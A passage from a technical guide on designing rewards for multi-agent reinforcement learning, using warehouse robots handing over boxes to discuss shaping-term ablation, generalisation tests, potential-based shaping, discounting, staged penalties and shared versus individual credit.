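Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when the designer is tuning a separate shaping reward, or when the agents' behaviour shows that the designer had misunderstood what people want. They object to changing the task measure to help a struggling learner. Running the trials with two different algorithms would also help, since the practitioners in Booth and colleagues' study often tuned a reward to just one.

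Once a reward works, the designer can remove one term, retrain the team and see whether deliveries fall. For example, the potential could start at the handover and give robot 1 nothing for taking a box from the shelf. If the team still learns, the simpler version is better because it has fewer weights to tune and fewer terms that can go wrong.

Starting from the full reward is safer than testing each term alone, because some terms work only together. In Urgun and Gungor's simulated kitchen, penalties for invalid soups did not help until the chefs also shared credit for useful ingredients. *Stronger-MAS* includes a version with almost no reward shaping, which helps separate the effect of the rewards from that of the learning algorithm.

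For the final test, the designer freezes the reward and trains new teams with new seeds, as Urgun did in unseen kitchens and battles. A new warehouse layout could easily expose a mistake in the reward. The potential of 6 for robot 2 depends on robot 2 being nearer the bay, so if the robots swap sides, it rewards moving boxes away from the bay. A potential based on the box's distance from the bay would transfer better. The designer should also test each robot with a partner from another team.

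### When pieces of advice conflict

**Guarantees and faster learning.** Potential-based shaping preserves the task's solutions, but an event bonus may guide learning more strongly and for longer. Designers should choose potential-based shaping when exploitation of a bonus would be expensive or hard to notice, for instance when robots train for weeks without supervision. If the team makes no deliveries even with several sensible potentials, a bonus is worth the risk. Designers should first check the bonus with the loop test, then fade it out once the team delivers regularly.

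Knox's rule is to specify how to measure outcomes, "not how to achieve them". The task measure should always follow this rule. Most shaping rewards give hints about method, and such hints belong there because a mistake in the shaping reward cannot change the definition of success.

**Discounting.** Knox advises against discounting when measuring performance in tasks that end, because people don't value outcomes that way. But most deep reinforcement learning algorithms need a discount factor. The designer can count deliveries without a discount to measure performance, and use a discount factor of 0.99 for learning and shaping.

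**A designer can introduce penalties all at once or in stages.** Ritz and colleagues found that six agents trained with every penalty from the start obeyed the emergency signal but failed to finish their work in time. When penalties were added later, the agents did both. Stages make sense in a simulator, where early collisions do no damage. Physical robots need the safety penalties from the start, even if they learn more slowly. In either case, the task measure should include the full penalties throughout, and only the training reward should change.

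**Shared and individual credit.** Individual rewards give an agent clearer feedback, while shared rewards give it a reason to help. Individual rewards should work better for skills that a robot can practise alone, such as steering around shelves, and shared rewards for handovers and other actions whose benefit comes only through what a partner does next.
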